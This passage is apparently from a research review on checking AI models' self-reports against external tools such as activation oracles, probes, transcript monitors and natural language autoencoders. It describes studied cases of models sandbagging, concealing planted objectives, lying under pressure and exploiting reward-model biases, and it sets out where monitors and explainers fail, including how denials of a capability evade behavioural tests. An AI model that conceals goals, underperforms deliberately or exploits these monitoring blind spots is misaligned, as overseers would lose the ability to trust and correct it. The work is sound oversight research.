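Auditing provides a more practical test. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of models to have known behaviours, such as acting as a car mechanic who downplays safety problems. They then trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes any of these models describe its own behaviour. They tested it on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that its developers had trained to have hidden behaviours, such as covert loyalty to a country, and not to confess them.

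Shenoy and colleagues had an AI investigator try each auditing tool and make ten guesses about each model, and counted a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals. Trained self-reports were the best source available, but the investigator still failed with them on about four models in ten.

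That is useful for finding leads, but the lack of a confession isn't enough reason to release a model. False confessions are also a problem. Shenoy and colleagues tried the adapter on two models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately underperform on tests. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' replies reported some kind of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of replies from AuditBench models that don't sandbag.

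A single claim of sandbagging therefore roughly doubles the odds that the model sandbags. If one model in a hundred does, the claim raises the probability from 1% to about 2%. Asking many times helps, because models that sandbag make such claims more often overall than models that don't, although replies from one model aren't independent. The signal is still useful because ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify these two models reliably.

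### From questions with answers to questions without

The explanations used to train a model come from outside methods. Li and colleagues got exact answers by deleting a hint, but many of the descriptions in their feature database were poor. Training rewards the explainer for reproducing the explanations it is given, including their errors. If the database usually described features by topic and left out their grammatical role, the explainer would probably learn to do the same, and the two would then agree even where both were wrong.

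However, the trained Llama explainer doesn't inherit every error in the database. One feature responded to phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The database described it as technical and computational terms, while the explainer correctly described it as comparisons and contrasts. When Li and colleagues had their simulator predict the features' activations from the descriptions, the explainer's descriptions scored 45.1 and the database's scored 43.3.

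The trained model probably improved on the descriptions it learned from because random errors in thousands of them partly cancel out during training, though systematic errors would not. The simulator had also learned from the same database, so it may share some of the database's biases. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B, a different model from the target, scored 45.2 once it had a mapping from the target's activations to its own. Improving on the training descriptions is therefore a benefit of training on many noisy examples, and it doesn't require privileged access.

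Nobody knows for certain whether an ordinary commercial model has a hidden goal, so researchers plant behaviours in models and test whether the models report kinds of behaviour they never learned to report. Shenoy and colleagues had some success with nine models they fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests written in code, a behaviour unlike any in the adapter's training. In 57.8% of runs, the planted behaviour was among the five judged most likely from the model's replies.

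A harder case was a model trained to exploit the biases of the system that scores its answers, and to conceal this aim. It reported 2 of its 52 planted behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it. It never stated the aim behind them, which an overseer would most want to know.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, applied the same method to versions of Qwen3-14B with seven different hidden behaviours. The rate of correct reports ranged from 0.00 to 1.00, depending on the behaviour and how they had trained the model. Where the method failed completely, the models named wrong behaviours in more than 95% of replies, so an overseer couldn't detect the failure by looking for missing answers. Their alternative, which trains a separate adapter for each model, detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false reports,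 but it requires the data used to fine-tune the model.

Overseers often want to know about a model's tendencies, such as how often it will give in to pressure. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested twelve models on nine sets of such behaviours. In one set, a model answers an exam question correctly, the user objects, and the experimenters record how often the model abandons its answer in each exam subject. They asked for predictions of these rates and measured how well the predictions correlated with the real rates, where 1 means the two follow the same pattern perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

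| Basis for the prediction | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Its answers about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

A model's statements about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its statements about AI in general. The average measured behaviour of other models predicted it better than either, with a correlation of 0.53. On two tests of whether AI agents follow a policy, where models differ sharply, a model's statements about itself did predict its behaviour better than its general statements, but other models' answers about themselves predicted it about as well overall.

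Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation that would reconcile this with the positive results on privileged access. Training can teach a model to report a property of one answer, such as whether a hint changed it, because that property is present in the computation that produces the answer. A tendency across thousands of conversations isn't present in any single computation. They also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the trained behaviours, but the gains did not extend widely to other behaviours, and the training changed the behaviour itself.

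A further difficulty is that asking a model about its current state can change that state. *Don't Ask* (2026) compared models' numerical ratings of their own emotional states with probes on their activations. The question itself shifted the activations, and the ratings mostly matched the activations after the shift. The paper recommends against using a self-report as a measurement unless someone has shown that it tracks the state before the question.

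One promising way to support a report without already knowing the correct answer is to test whether the report and the behaviour it describes have a common cause inside the model, as *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) does. In models that reported their preferences accurately, the preferences were represented in the same place as the apparent mechanism for reporting them. So far the method works only for simple preferences in one family of models. It can also only distinguish groups of accurate models from groups of inaccurate ones, so it can't yet show whether a particular model's reports are accurate.

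### Having the information and stating it

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, gave GPT-4.1 secret objectives in its instructions. In one task, the model planned a day trip for a user while arranging to share the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. The experimenters instructed it to keep this confidential. When they asked whether it had a hidden objective, it always denied having one. It had the information, because the objective was in its prompt.

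They then fine-tuned the model on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts, in which it gave a right or wrong answer and then truthfully said whether the answer was right. Afterwards, it nearly always admitted its hidden objectives, and it falsely claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives admitted with the share of admissions that are true, rose from 0 to 0.98. Since none of the training exchanges mentioned hidden objectives, the training must have changed the model's willingness to disclose what it already had access to.

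Honesty learned on trivial questions carried over to serious ones, which is encouraging for overseers. But Li, Phuong and Tan tested only objectives written in the prompt. A model may conceal a goal it acquired in training, and it may also have trouble detecting that goal. The trained model was also less forthcoming when questions used words such as "harm".

A model can also misreport without any instruction or motive. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined how Gemma-3-27B answers when asked whether it detects an injected concept. Some features in the network push it towards "no" by default. An injected concept activates other features that suppress these, so the model sometimes answers "yes". The experimenters suspected that safety training also teaches models to deny having thoughts, so they removed the activation direction associated with refusing requests. Detection rose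 from 10.8% to 63.8% of trials, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Many of the original denials therefore came from a trained habit rather than a lack of information.

Blandfort and Pawar found a milder form of the same tendency. On tests where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. They conclude that overseers shouldn't treat a model's "I would not" as reassurance.

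### Why absence is the hardest claim

Barez and colleagues recommend self-reports for three purposes: suggesting hypotheses for other methods to test, quickly choosing which outputs or components to examine more closely, and explaining a model to people at their level of expertise. Errors in the first two uses usually waste only some effort, because someone checks the report afterwards. Explanations for users seem riskier, since a doctor who receives a fluent but wrong account of a diagnosis may have no way to check it.

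They consider self-reports insufficient for formal guarantees, which need causal evidence, and for adversarial settings, where the model has a strong incentive to misreport. They also do not accept self-reports as proof that a model has no deceptive reasoning or hidden objectives. They call self-reports "relatively weak evidence" that needs independent validation.

Claims of absence are hard to check partly because they give the overseer nothing specific to test. If a model reports that it relied on a hint, the overseer can delete the hint and see whether the answer changes. But to confirm that a model has no hidden objective, the overseer would have to examine every situation in which one might appear. A model would also deny having a hidden objective if it had one it couldn't detect, was concealing one, or had a habit of answering no.

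The value of a denial depends on how often a model with a hidden objective would admit it. If that probability is *r*, and models without hidden objectives never claim to have one, a denial multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by 1 − *r*. If *r* is 0.9, the odds fall to a tenth of what they were. For GPT-4.1 before its honesty training, *r* was 0 in these tests, so its denials did not change the odds.

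Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a more general limit. He describes a system by the inputs it can't tell apart. Let *P*(*s*) be what the system perceives when it receives an input *s*. Two inputs *s*₁ and *s*₂ look the same to it when *P*(*s*₁) = *P*(*s*₂). Anything the system outputs depends on what it perceives, so it has the form *g*(*P*(*s*)) for some function *g*, and therefore

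*g*(*P*(*s*₁)) = *g*(*P*(*s*₂)).

If a system produces the same outputs for two inputs, its self-reports are also the same and can't indicate that the inputs differ. One of Mahran's examples is a system that reads the final answers of worked solutions and misreads every 8 as a 3. Nothing it perceives when it reads an 8 could reveal the mistake, so it can learn of the mistake only from something that distinguishes the two digits. The proof covers only inputs shown separately, so the system might still notice a difference if it saw a 3 and an 8 side by side.

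Mahran then considers a system that chooses its reports strategically. Behavioural tests can expose the system if it falsely claims to have an ability, but not if it falsely claims to lack one and answers accordingly. If it falsely claims to distinguish 3 from 8, an examiner who can tell them apart can expose it by showing it each digit and asking which it is. If it falsely claims that it can't distinguish them, it can answer exactly as a system with that weakness would.

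Outside instruments have the same limit. If a probe gives two activations different scores, they differ, but equal scores don't show that they are the same. The simplest probe gives the same score to any two activations that differ only at right angles to its direction. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so such a probe detects no differences in 4,095 of them. Replacing the self-report with a probe therefore doesn't solve the problem of absence, and adding a second probe helps the overseer distinguish more activations only if it gives different scores to some that the first probe scores the same.

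The theory is idealised in that it treats two inputs as either distinguishable or not, whereas real models distinguish things by degrees and give varying answers. It shows that perfect concealment is possible, but not that any model could work out how to do it. Mahran also counts the ability to copy an input as perceiving it, so by his definition a chatbot that can repeat any prompt word for word has no blind spots about text. The algebra matters more when applied to internal causes. If the part of a network that writes the explanation receives the same signal whether the hint or the question determined the answer, the explanation will be the same in both cases.

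### Weighing reports by type of question

Despite these objections, self-reports are still worth collecting, because they take little effort to obtain and some contain information that an outsider would need far more data to recover. How much a report should change an overseer's mind depends on two measured rates: how often the model says yes when the answer is yes, and how often it says yes when the answer is no. The table gives the resulting multiplier on the odds for single replies in two of the experiments, where a multiplier of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

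| Self-report | Says yes when true | Says yes when false | A yes multiplies the odds by | A no multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging, with the introspection adapter | 33.0% | 15.8% | 2.1 | 0.80 |
| Injected concept, ordinary Gemma-3-27B | 10.8% | 0.0% | A very large number | 0.89 |
| Injected concept, Gemma-3-27B without its refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% | 8.7 | 0.39 |

A yes from the ordinary Gemma is strong evidence that a concept was injected, but a no provides almost no evidence against it. Removing the refusal direction makes a yes weaker evidence and a no stronger evidence. An overall accuracy figure would hide this difference between yes and no answers, as well as differences between types of question. For introspection adapters, results on different types of question ranged from complete success to complete failure.

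The rates also apply only under conditions similar to those of the test. An overseer who has tested a model's self-reports only on exam hints does not know how reliable they are on hidden objectives. If the model admits to a hidden objective, that is worth investigating, but a denial should leave the overseer about as worried as before.

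## What external explainers can see and where they go wrong

An overseer who can't verify a model's self-report will want a second account from outside the model. Every tool that supplies one makes its own errors, which depend largely on the tool's input and training. A tool that receives only text will miss a motive that leaves no trace in the text, and one that turns activations into sentences can produce claims that the activations don't support.

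### Transcript monitors

A transcript monitor is a language model that reads the transcript of another model's conversation and judges whether something went wrong. It receives only text and usually needs no special training. The overseer prompts it with the transcript and asks, for example, whether the assistant changed its answer to please the user. The monitor returns a verdict or a probability, which researchers score on cases where they already know the answer.

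*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compared this method with several others on transcripts from Qwen3.6-27B. The five tests covered giving way to a user's opinion, lying under pressure, cheating on coding tasks, making false claims such as having run code, and giving estimates skewed by the model's own values. A more capable outside model that read the transcripts had an average AUROC of 0.828, and asking Qwen a follow-up question gave 0.776. A version of Qwen trained to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role reached 0.907. Its lead was largest on giving way to users and on skewed estimates, where the transcript may show no sign of the problem.

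The paper attributes part of this lead to privileged access, because two other models trained on the same data averaged only 0.684 and 0.647. But both did worse than the transcript monitor, which had no such training, so their scores probably understate what an outsider can do. The observer leads the monitor by 8 points, compared with 22 or more over the two trained models. The tests also varied in size, and the one on cheating had only 40 cases.

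The experimenters switched off Qwen's written reasoning to make monitoring harder. An overseer who can read a model's reasoning has more evidence, but can still only guess at what the model works out without writing it down. The advantage of reading the reasoning may be shrinking. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

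### Probes and labelled features

A probe turns activations, usually from a few chosen layers, into a score for one property. It takes very little compute to run, but each new property requires a new probe and a new set of labelled examples.

A probe can also score well by detecting the wrong thing. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, a game in which a player hints at a secret word without saying it. Each copy had one secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon". Probes identified the word almost perfectly, even when the conversation had nothing to do with the game. But the training and test examples came from the same copies, so the probes may have learned to recognise each copy instead of its word.

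Sparse autoencoders don't need a question in advance. They approximate an activation *h* as a sum of directions from a fixed dictionary,

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …,

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction and each *f* is its strength. Training rewards a close approximation in which nearly all the strengths are zero. The result is a short list of active features, which can include something nobody thought to look for.

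The features have no names, so a person or a language model has to examine the texts that activate each one most strongly and write a label. Researchers score the dictionary by how closely it approximates activations and the labels by how well they predict where a feature will be active. The labels can be wrong, as many were in the database that Li and colleagues used for training, and the dictionary may have no feature for the concept that matters.

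### How an activation oracle works

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer free-form questions about another model's activations. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, describes the method as follows:

1. Run the target on some text and record its activations at one or more positions.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains a question, such as "What is the secret word?", and one placeholder for each recorded activation.
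3. When the oracle processes a placeholder, add the recorded activation to the oracle's own activations at an early layer.
4. Let the oracle write its answer. It has the question and the activations, but not the text they came from.

The oracle usually starts as a copy of the target. It then trains on about a million examples. Some 600,000 of these ask it to predict words just before or after the position where researchers recorded an activation. Others ask yes-or-no questions about the text, such as whether it expresses a positive sentiment. The rest concern conversations in which a system prompt told the target how to behave, for instance like a pirate, and a model that had read the system prompt wrote the answers. All these answers come from text that researchers can read. Researchers don't have a set of correct answers about what the target was computing.

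Researchers therefore score oracles mainly on planted secrets. In Anthropic's tests, oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks, even though they had been trained only on activations from before the target model acquired its secret. Bersia and Gaintseva found that such an oracle named the exact Taboo word 93% of the time when the target was giving a helpful hint.

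Anthropic also warned that an oracle may be too capable. Suppose the target represents several clues about a user but never combines them. An oracle trained to describe users might combine the clues itself and answer that the user is Irish. The answer could be correct about the user but wrongly attribute the inference to the target.

### The case against current oracles

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, March 2026) tested oracles on safety-related tasks, mostly with Qwen3-32B as the target. Of the answers to 77 questions about the target's reasoning on problems in subjects such as geometry and physics, 49.4% were vague or generic. Other answers were specific but wrong. When the oracle had to predict the result of an arithmetic problem before the target wrote it, its answers included "10" and "12" for every problem, even those whose results were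 138 and −8369.

Their main concern was text inversion. An oracle is trained mostly to recover nearby words, so it can reconstruct the text from the activations and base its answer on that text. The overseer then learns only what a transcript monitor could have supplied.

To test for this, they wrote pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the target's working on both versions. The words were identical, but the target's internal state should have differed. The oracle classified both versions the same way in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and when nothing was missing, it still reported missing information 59% of the time.

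They also asked why the target was about to change course at points in its reasoning where it wrote something like "Wait". About 10% of the answers were correct and specific. About 5% remained after they removed those that a language model could have worked out from the preceding text.

An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. Qwen models avoid some topics that are sensitive in China, and an oracle built from Qwen has Qwen's knowledge of them. When asked what the target was hiding about Tiananmen Square, the oracle sometimes revealed more with no activations inserted than with the real ones.

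At least one result was positive. The experimenters shifted the target's activations in the direction of "pirate", so slightly that its text hardly changed. A language model reading the text didn't detect the change, but the oracle did. In this case, at least, the oracle must have used information that the text didn't reveal.

### Attempts to build better oracles

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, accepted much of this criticism and changed the training. Nanda worked on both papers. The team's most useful change was a new set of training questions. A language model split a piece of the target's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part. It chose questions that were hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from the target's activations on that part. The researchers also trained on more of the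 target's own writing, used five neighbouring layers instead of one, and inserted the activations more strongly.

On their benchmark, where 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. They call the gain in capability marginal and the gain in usability substantial. The new questions seem to have increased the number of invented details at first, apparently because a specific answer can be wrong in more ways than a vague one. Later changes reduced that number, but the improved oracles still hallucinate frequently.

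They argued that part of the earlier criticism came from poor measurement. Many oracles answer "No" by default, so on a sycophancy test the original oracle was right only 50% of the time. When they compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", its AUROC was 0.83. Jakkli and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.60 on their own sycophancy test, which the default "No" doesn't fully explain, because AUROC doesn't normally depend on the threshold for answering "Yes". But their test used only 20 prompts, so the true AUROC could easily be 0.1 higher or lower.

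An oracle that receives too few activations also does badly. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why a model was about to change course, it averaged 1.26 out of 5 with activations from only the last position and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 positions. With the last 50, it also scored higher than Qwen3-8B reading the full text.

An overseer can filter out some errors by asking the same question repeatedly. In a Taboo test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised this to 94.3%, but left 19.4% of the cases. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) likewise found that the frequency of the most common answer across resamples was a better guide to confidence than the probabilities the oracle assigned to its words. Repetition won't catch consistent errors, though, such as an oracle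 answering "10" to every arithmetic problem.

The wording of the question also affects an oracle's answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained oracles for comparison and found that simple rewordings of the questions changed the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) presents each two-option question to its oracle with the options in both orders and averages the results, in case the oracle is biased towards the last option.

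Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published work in August 2026 on scaling oracles to models with a trillion weights. Transluce trained its oracle for Qwen3.6-27B to predict the model's behaviour and reconstruct its input. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used an early version of this oracle that received activations from all 64 layers at every position, whereas the paper's own probe used six layers over the last exchange. The paper still relied mainly on probes, partly because oracles cost far more to run.

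*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports an average AUROC of 0.796 for Transluce's oracle across the five tests described above, below the 0.828 for a model that only read the transcript. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles given extra training on narrow tasks did no better than simple probes. They recommend oracles for open-ended questions about activations, where nobody could label enough examples to train a probe.

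### Predictive concept decoders

Restricting what the answering model receives can make an oracle's answer easier to check. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a tool with two parts. One turns the target's activations into a short list of readable concepts, and the other uses that list to answer a question about the target's behaviour. Training rewards accurate answers. With more training, the tool's answers became more accurate and its concepts became easier for people to interpret. The tool also revealed things that targets had failed to report, including secret hints and implanted concepts.

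The list of concepts lets an overseer see what an answer could have drawn on. If the question is whether a hint influenced the target and no concept on the list relates to hints, the overseer has reason to doubt a confident "yes". But information that doesn't fit on the list can't reach the answer, and the language model that writes the answer may fill the gap with a plausible guess. Concept labels can also be wrong, just like the labels of autoencoder features.

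### How a natural language autoencoder works

Natural language autoencoders need neither a question nor a set of correct answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pair two models, both of which start as copies of the target:

1. A verbaliser receives one activation *h* from the target and writes a description *z* of up to a few hundred words.
2. A reconstructor receives only the description and produces a list of numbers, *R*(*z*), that should match the original activation.
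3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close match, and also teaches the reconstructor to make closer matches from them.

The quantity they minimise is the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation,

*L* = E‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖².

An untrained verbaliser produces nonsense, so both models first train on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. During the main training, a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from ordinary language.

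The researchers report rebuilding quality as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − *L*/*V*, where *V* is the average squared distance of activations from their mean. A tool that always returned the mean would score 0, and perfect rebuilding would score 1. Their autoencoders scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

They also tested the descriptions on facts they could establish from the text, such as a user's occupation. The descriptions revealed more of these facts as training went on, though the gains were sometimes small. On one classification test, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

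An explainer that doesn't need a question can reveal something an overseer might not think to ask about. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explainer's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt contained an obvious cue. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. With an activation oracle, an overseer would have had to think of asking about Russian.

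### Why accurate rebuilding does not make each sentence true

A description affects the score only through the activation that the reconstructor builds from it. If *R*(*z*₁) = *R*(*z*₂), the two descriptions get the same reward, even if one is true and the other contains a false sentence that has no effect on the reconstruction.

False details in a description can even help rebuild the activation. In one case, the target processed a text about Korean historical records, and the description named a source the text never mentioned, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. The title was wrong, but it probably helped because it still indicates Korean court history.

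The verbaliser and reconstructor could also develop a private code. In some early runs without the practice summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the rebuilding score rose. The finished autoencoders seem mostly free of this problem, since rewording the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked individual claims against the text and found that a substantial share were false. That share stayed roughly flat during training, while rebuilding improved. Deleting true claims hurt rebuilding more on average than deleting false ones, but the results for single claims were too noisy to show which were true. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more reliable than isolated ones.

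These findings concern claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading it. There is no text for checking the claims an overseer cares about most, such as a claim that the model is planning to mislead a grader. The same rules of thumb may apply to those claims, but nobody has shown that they do.

Autoencoders can also miss things in long transcripts. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation, so covering a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. The researchers often sampled 50 positions instead. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, this sampling caught fewer cases than reading the model's written reasoning, which sometimes stated the suspicion openly in a passage the sample had missed.

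### Natural language autoencoders in audits

The most demanding test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to pursue a planted aim. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit most of these biases, such as by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it showed in its report that the model was exploiting biases it had learned about.

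According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data. Without one, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias.

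The grading may have favoured the researchers' tool, because they had extended an earlier rule to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, although they also tuned the grader to match their own judgements of 22 reports. The autoencoder helped identify the aim behind the habits but did not significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found. It raised the auditor's success rate when the auditor could search all the training data, but added nothing when the auditor could search only the data from the first stage of training. That data included the documents about the invented study, and searching it worked well without the autoencoder.

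Success also depended on the layer. The autoencoder that revealed the aim used activations from just before the middle of the network. Explanations from one trained on activations two-thirds of the way through often described individual habits but never mentioned reward models. An overseer auditing a real model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose.

A failed search, like a model's denial, is weak evidence that the model has no hidden aim. If an auditor finds the hidden aim in 15% of the models that have one, a failed search lowers the odds of a hidden aim by only 15%, even if the auditor never raises a false alarm.

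### When the target changes

Developers retrain their models often, and an explainer built for one version may not suit the next. A probe shows the problem most simply. Suppose a property moves activations a distance *s* along a direction *u*, and the probe measures the direction *v*, with both directions of length 1. The property then changes the probe's score by

*s*⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *s* cos *θ*,

where *θ* is the angle between them. If retraining turns *u* by 60 degrees away from *v*, the signal falls by half. Retraining might also shift all the activations by the same amount. The ranking of cases, and so the AUROC, would stay the same, but an alarm threshold set on the old model would now produce too many alarms or too few.

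Explainers that write sentences can go out of date without obvious signs, because their output stays fluent. But the evidence suggests that they often still work after modest changes to the model. Anthropic's oracles could read fine-tuned models though trained only on the original, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between versions of a model, though they didn't study it carefully.

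Retraining the explainer on the new version doesn't always help. Bersia and Gaintseva compared three kinds of oracle on targets that were fine-tuned only on the game Taboo and played it helpfully. An oracle trained on the original model named the secret word in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a target with a different secret word and 35% for those trained on a target with the same secret word. Probes could still find the word inside these last oracles, so they had the information but often failed to report it. One plausible explanation is that the secret word left a trace in nearly every training example without helping to answer the questions, so the oracles learned to ignore it. The differences were smaller for targets trained to refuse questions about the secret.

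Self-explanation can adapt to such changes better. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo et al.) trained Qwen3-8B on fixed explanations of its original behaviour while penalising changes in that behaviour, but the behaviour still changed somewhat. Where the original and current behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time on exam questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements about Reddit posts and 63% on refusals.

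The researchers checked whether the new behaviour was just easier to explain. A fresh copy of Qwen, trained to explain the changed model, was right 78.5% of the time, while the changed model was right about itself roughly 88% of the time.

Another experiment shows how inaccurate an out-of-date explainer can be. Alongside explanation training, Guo and colleagues taught a model to give particular answers to nonsense questions, but not to explain those answers. This model correctly predicted how deleting a hint would affect its answers to these questions 90.5% of the time. A model with the same explanation training but no exposure to the nonsense questions predicted the first model's answers no better than chance.

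The trained model's explanations may stay accurate as its behaviour changes because they use some of the same computation as its answers. When the experimenters swapped activations between prompts, the effects on the answer and on the explanation had a correlation of 0.89. Without the training penalty on changes in behaviour, the correlation was 0.53 and the explanations matched the original behaviour better than the current one. The advantage therefore depends on how developers train the model. Each model in these experiments learned to explain only one kind of influence, so the results don't show that self-explanations in general stay up to date.

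### Blind spots by explainer

External explainers make errors of their own, so an overseer who grades self-reports by their agreement with an explainer will reward models for sharing its errors. Suppose a model's yes-or-no reports are right 90% of the time, an explainer is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases, so the reports will appear less accurate than the explainer when they are actually more accurate. A perfect self-reporter would score 80%, while a model that had learned to copy the explainer, errors included, would score 100%.

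| Explainer | What it receives | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript monitor | Text | Anything the target works out without writing it down |
| Probe | Activations from chosen layers | Every property it wasn't trained on; it may also track something that merely accompanies the right one |
| Labelled autoencoder features | Activations, usually from one layer | Concepts with no entry in the dictionary, and features with wrong labels |
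| Activation oracle | Selected activations and a question | The target's own reasoning, if the answer comes from nearby words, the question or the oracle's knowledge |
| Predictive concept decoder | Activations, reduced to a short list of concepts | Anything the list leaves out |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation at a time | Information at other layers and positions; it also invents details |

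## When a second account counts as independent

An overseer may ask a model about hidden faults and get the same answer from an external explainer. The explainer's account adds little if it tends to be wrong in the same cases as the model's, however accurate it is on its own.

Two sources are conditionally independent when their errors are unrelated given the true state of affairs. If *A* and *B* are the two reports and *S* is the true state, then

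*P*(*A* and *B* | *S*) = *P*(*A* | *S*) × *P*(*B* | *S*).

The condition on *S* matters because good sources agree by tracking *S*, and that agreement doesn't count against their independence. The readings of two working thermometers rise and fall together because both follow the temperature. The thermometers fail to be independent only if, at a given temperature, one is more likely to read high when the other does, perhaps because both hang on the same sunny wall.

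### What agreement is worth

Suppose we review 1,000 models and 100 have a hidden fault. Self-reports are clean for 30% of the faulty models and 95% of the sound ones, and an external explainer has the same error rates. Among the models with clean self-reports, 30 are faulty and 855 are sound, so a clean self-report lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 30/885, or about 3.4%.

If the explainer is conditionally independent of the self-report, it clears 30% of those 30 faulty models and 95% of the 855 sound ones. That leaves 9 faulty models and about 812 sound ones, so the chance that a cleared model is faulty is 9/821, or about 1.1%.

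If the explainer repeats the self-report half the time, it clears 15 of the 30 faulty models with clean self-reports by repetition and 30% of the other 15, for an average total of 19.5. Of the 855 sound models with clean self-reports, it clears 427.5 by repetition and 95% of the rest, for a total of about 834. The chance that a model with two clean reports is faulty is then 19.5/853, or about 2.3%. If the explainer always repeated the self-report, that chance would stay at 3.4%.

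An independent clean report multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.30/0.95, or 0.32. A clean report from the explainer that repeats half the time multiplies them by 0.65/0.975, or 0.67. An overseer would need about three explainers of this kind to match one independent explainer.

This can't be seen from the agreement rate. The independent pair would agree on 87% of all models and the dependent pair on 94%, so the less informative pair has the higher agreement rate.

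Unlike agreement, disagreement is equally strong evidence even when the explainer sometimes repeats the self-report. An explainer that reports a fault after a clean self-report can't have been repeating it, so the alarm still multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.70/0.05, or 14. Repetition does make such alarms rarer. Among the 100 faulty models, the number with a clean self-report and an alarm falls from 21 to 10.5.

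### Programs written apart that failed together

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. Its promised reliability depended on the assumption that separately written versions would fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

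Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, we would expect two or more to fail on the same input about 126 times. This happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. All the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed affected programs from both universities, so physical separation hadn't prevented them. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming shared several faults with others.

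One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that testing may catch unusual mistakes more easily and leave the common ones in place. A developer who improves an explainer by investigating its disagreements with other tools would get the same result, because errors that all the tools make produce no disagreement.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Forty-eight programs passed the entry test. Two or more of them failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Pairs of imperfect programs from different agent systems were a little less likely to fail on exactly the same inputs (55%) than pairs from the same system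 (65%).

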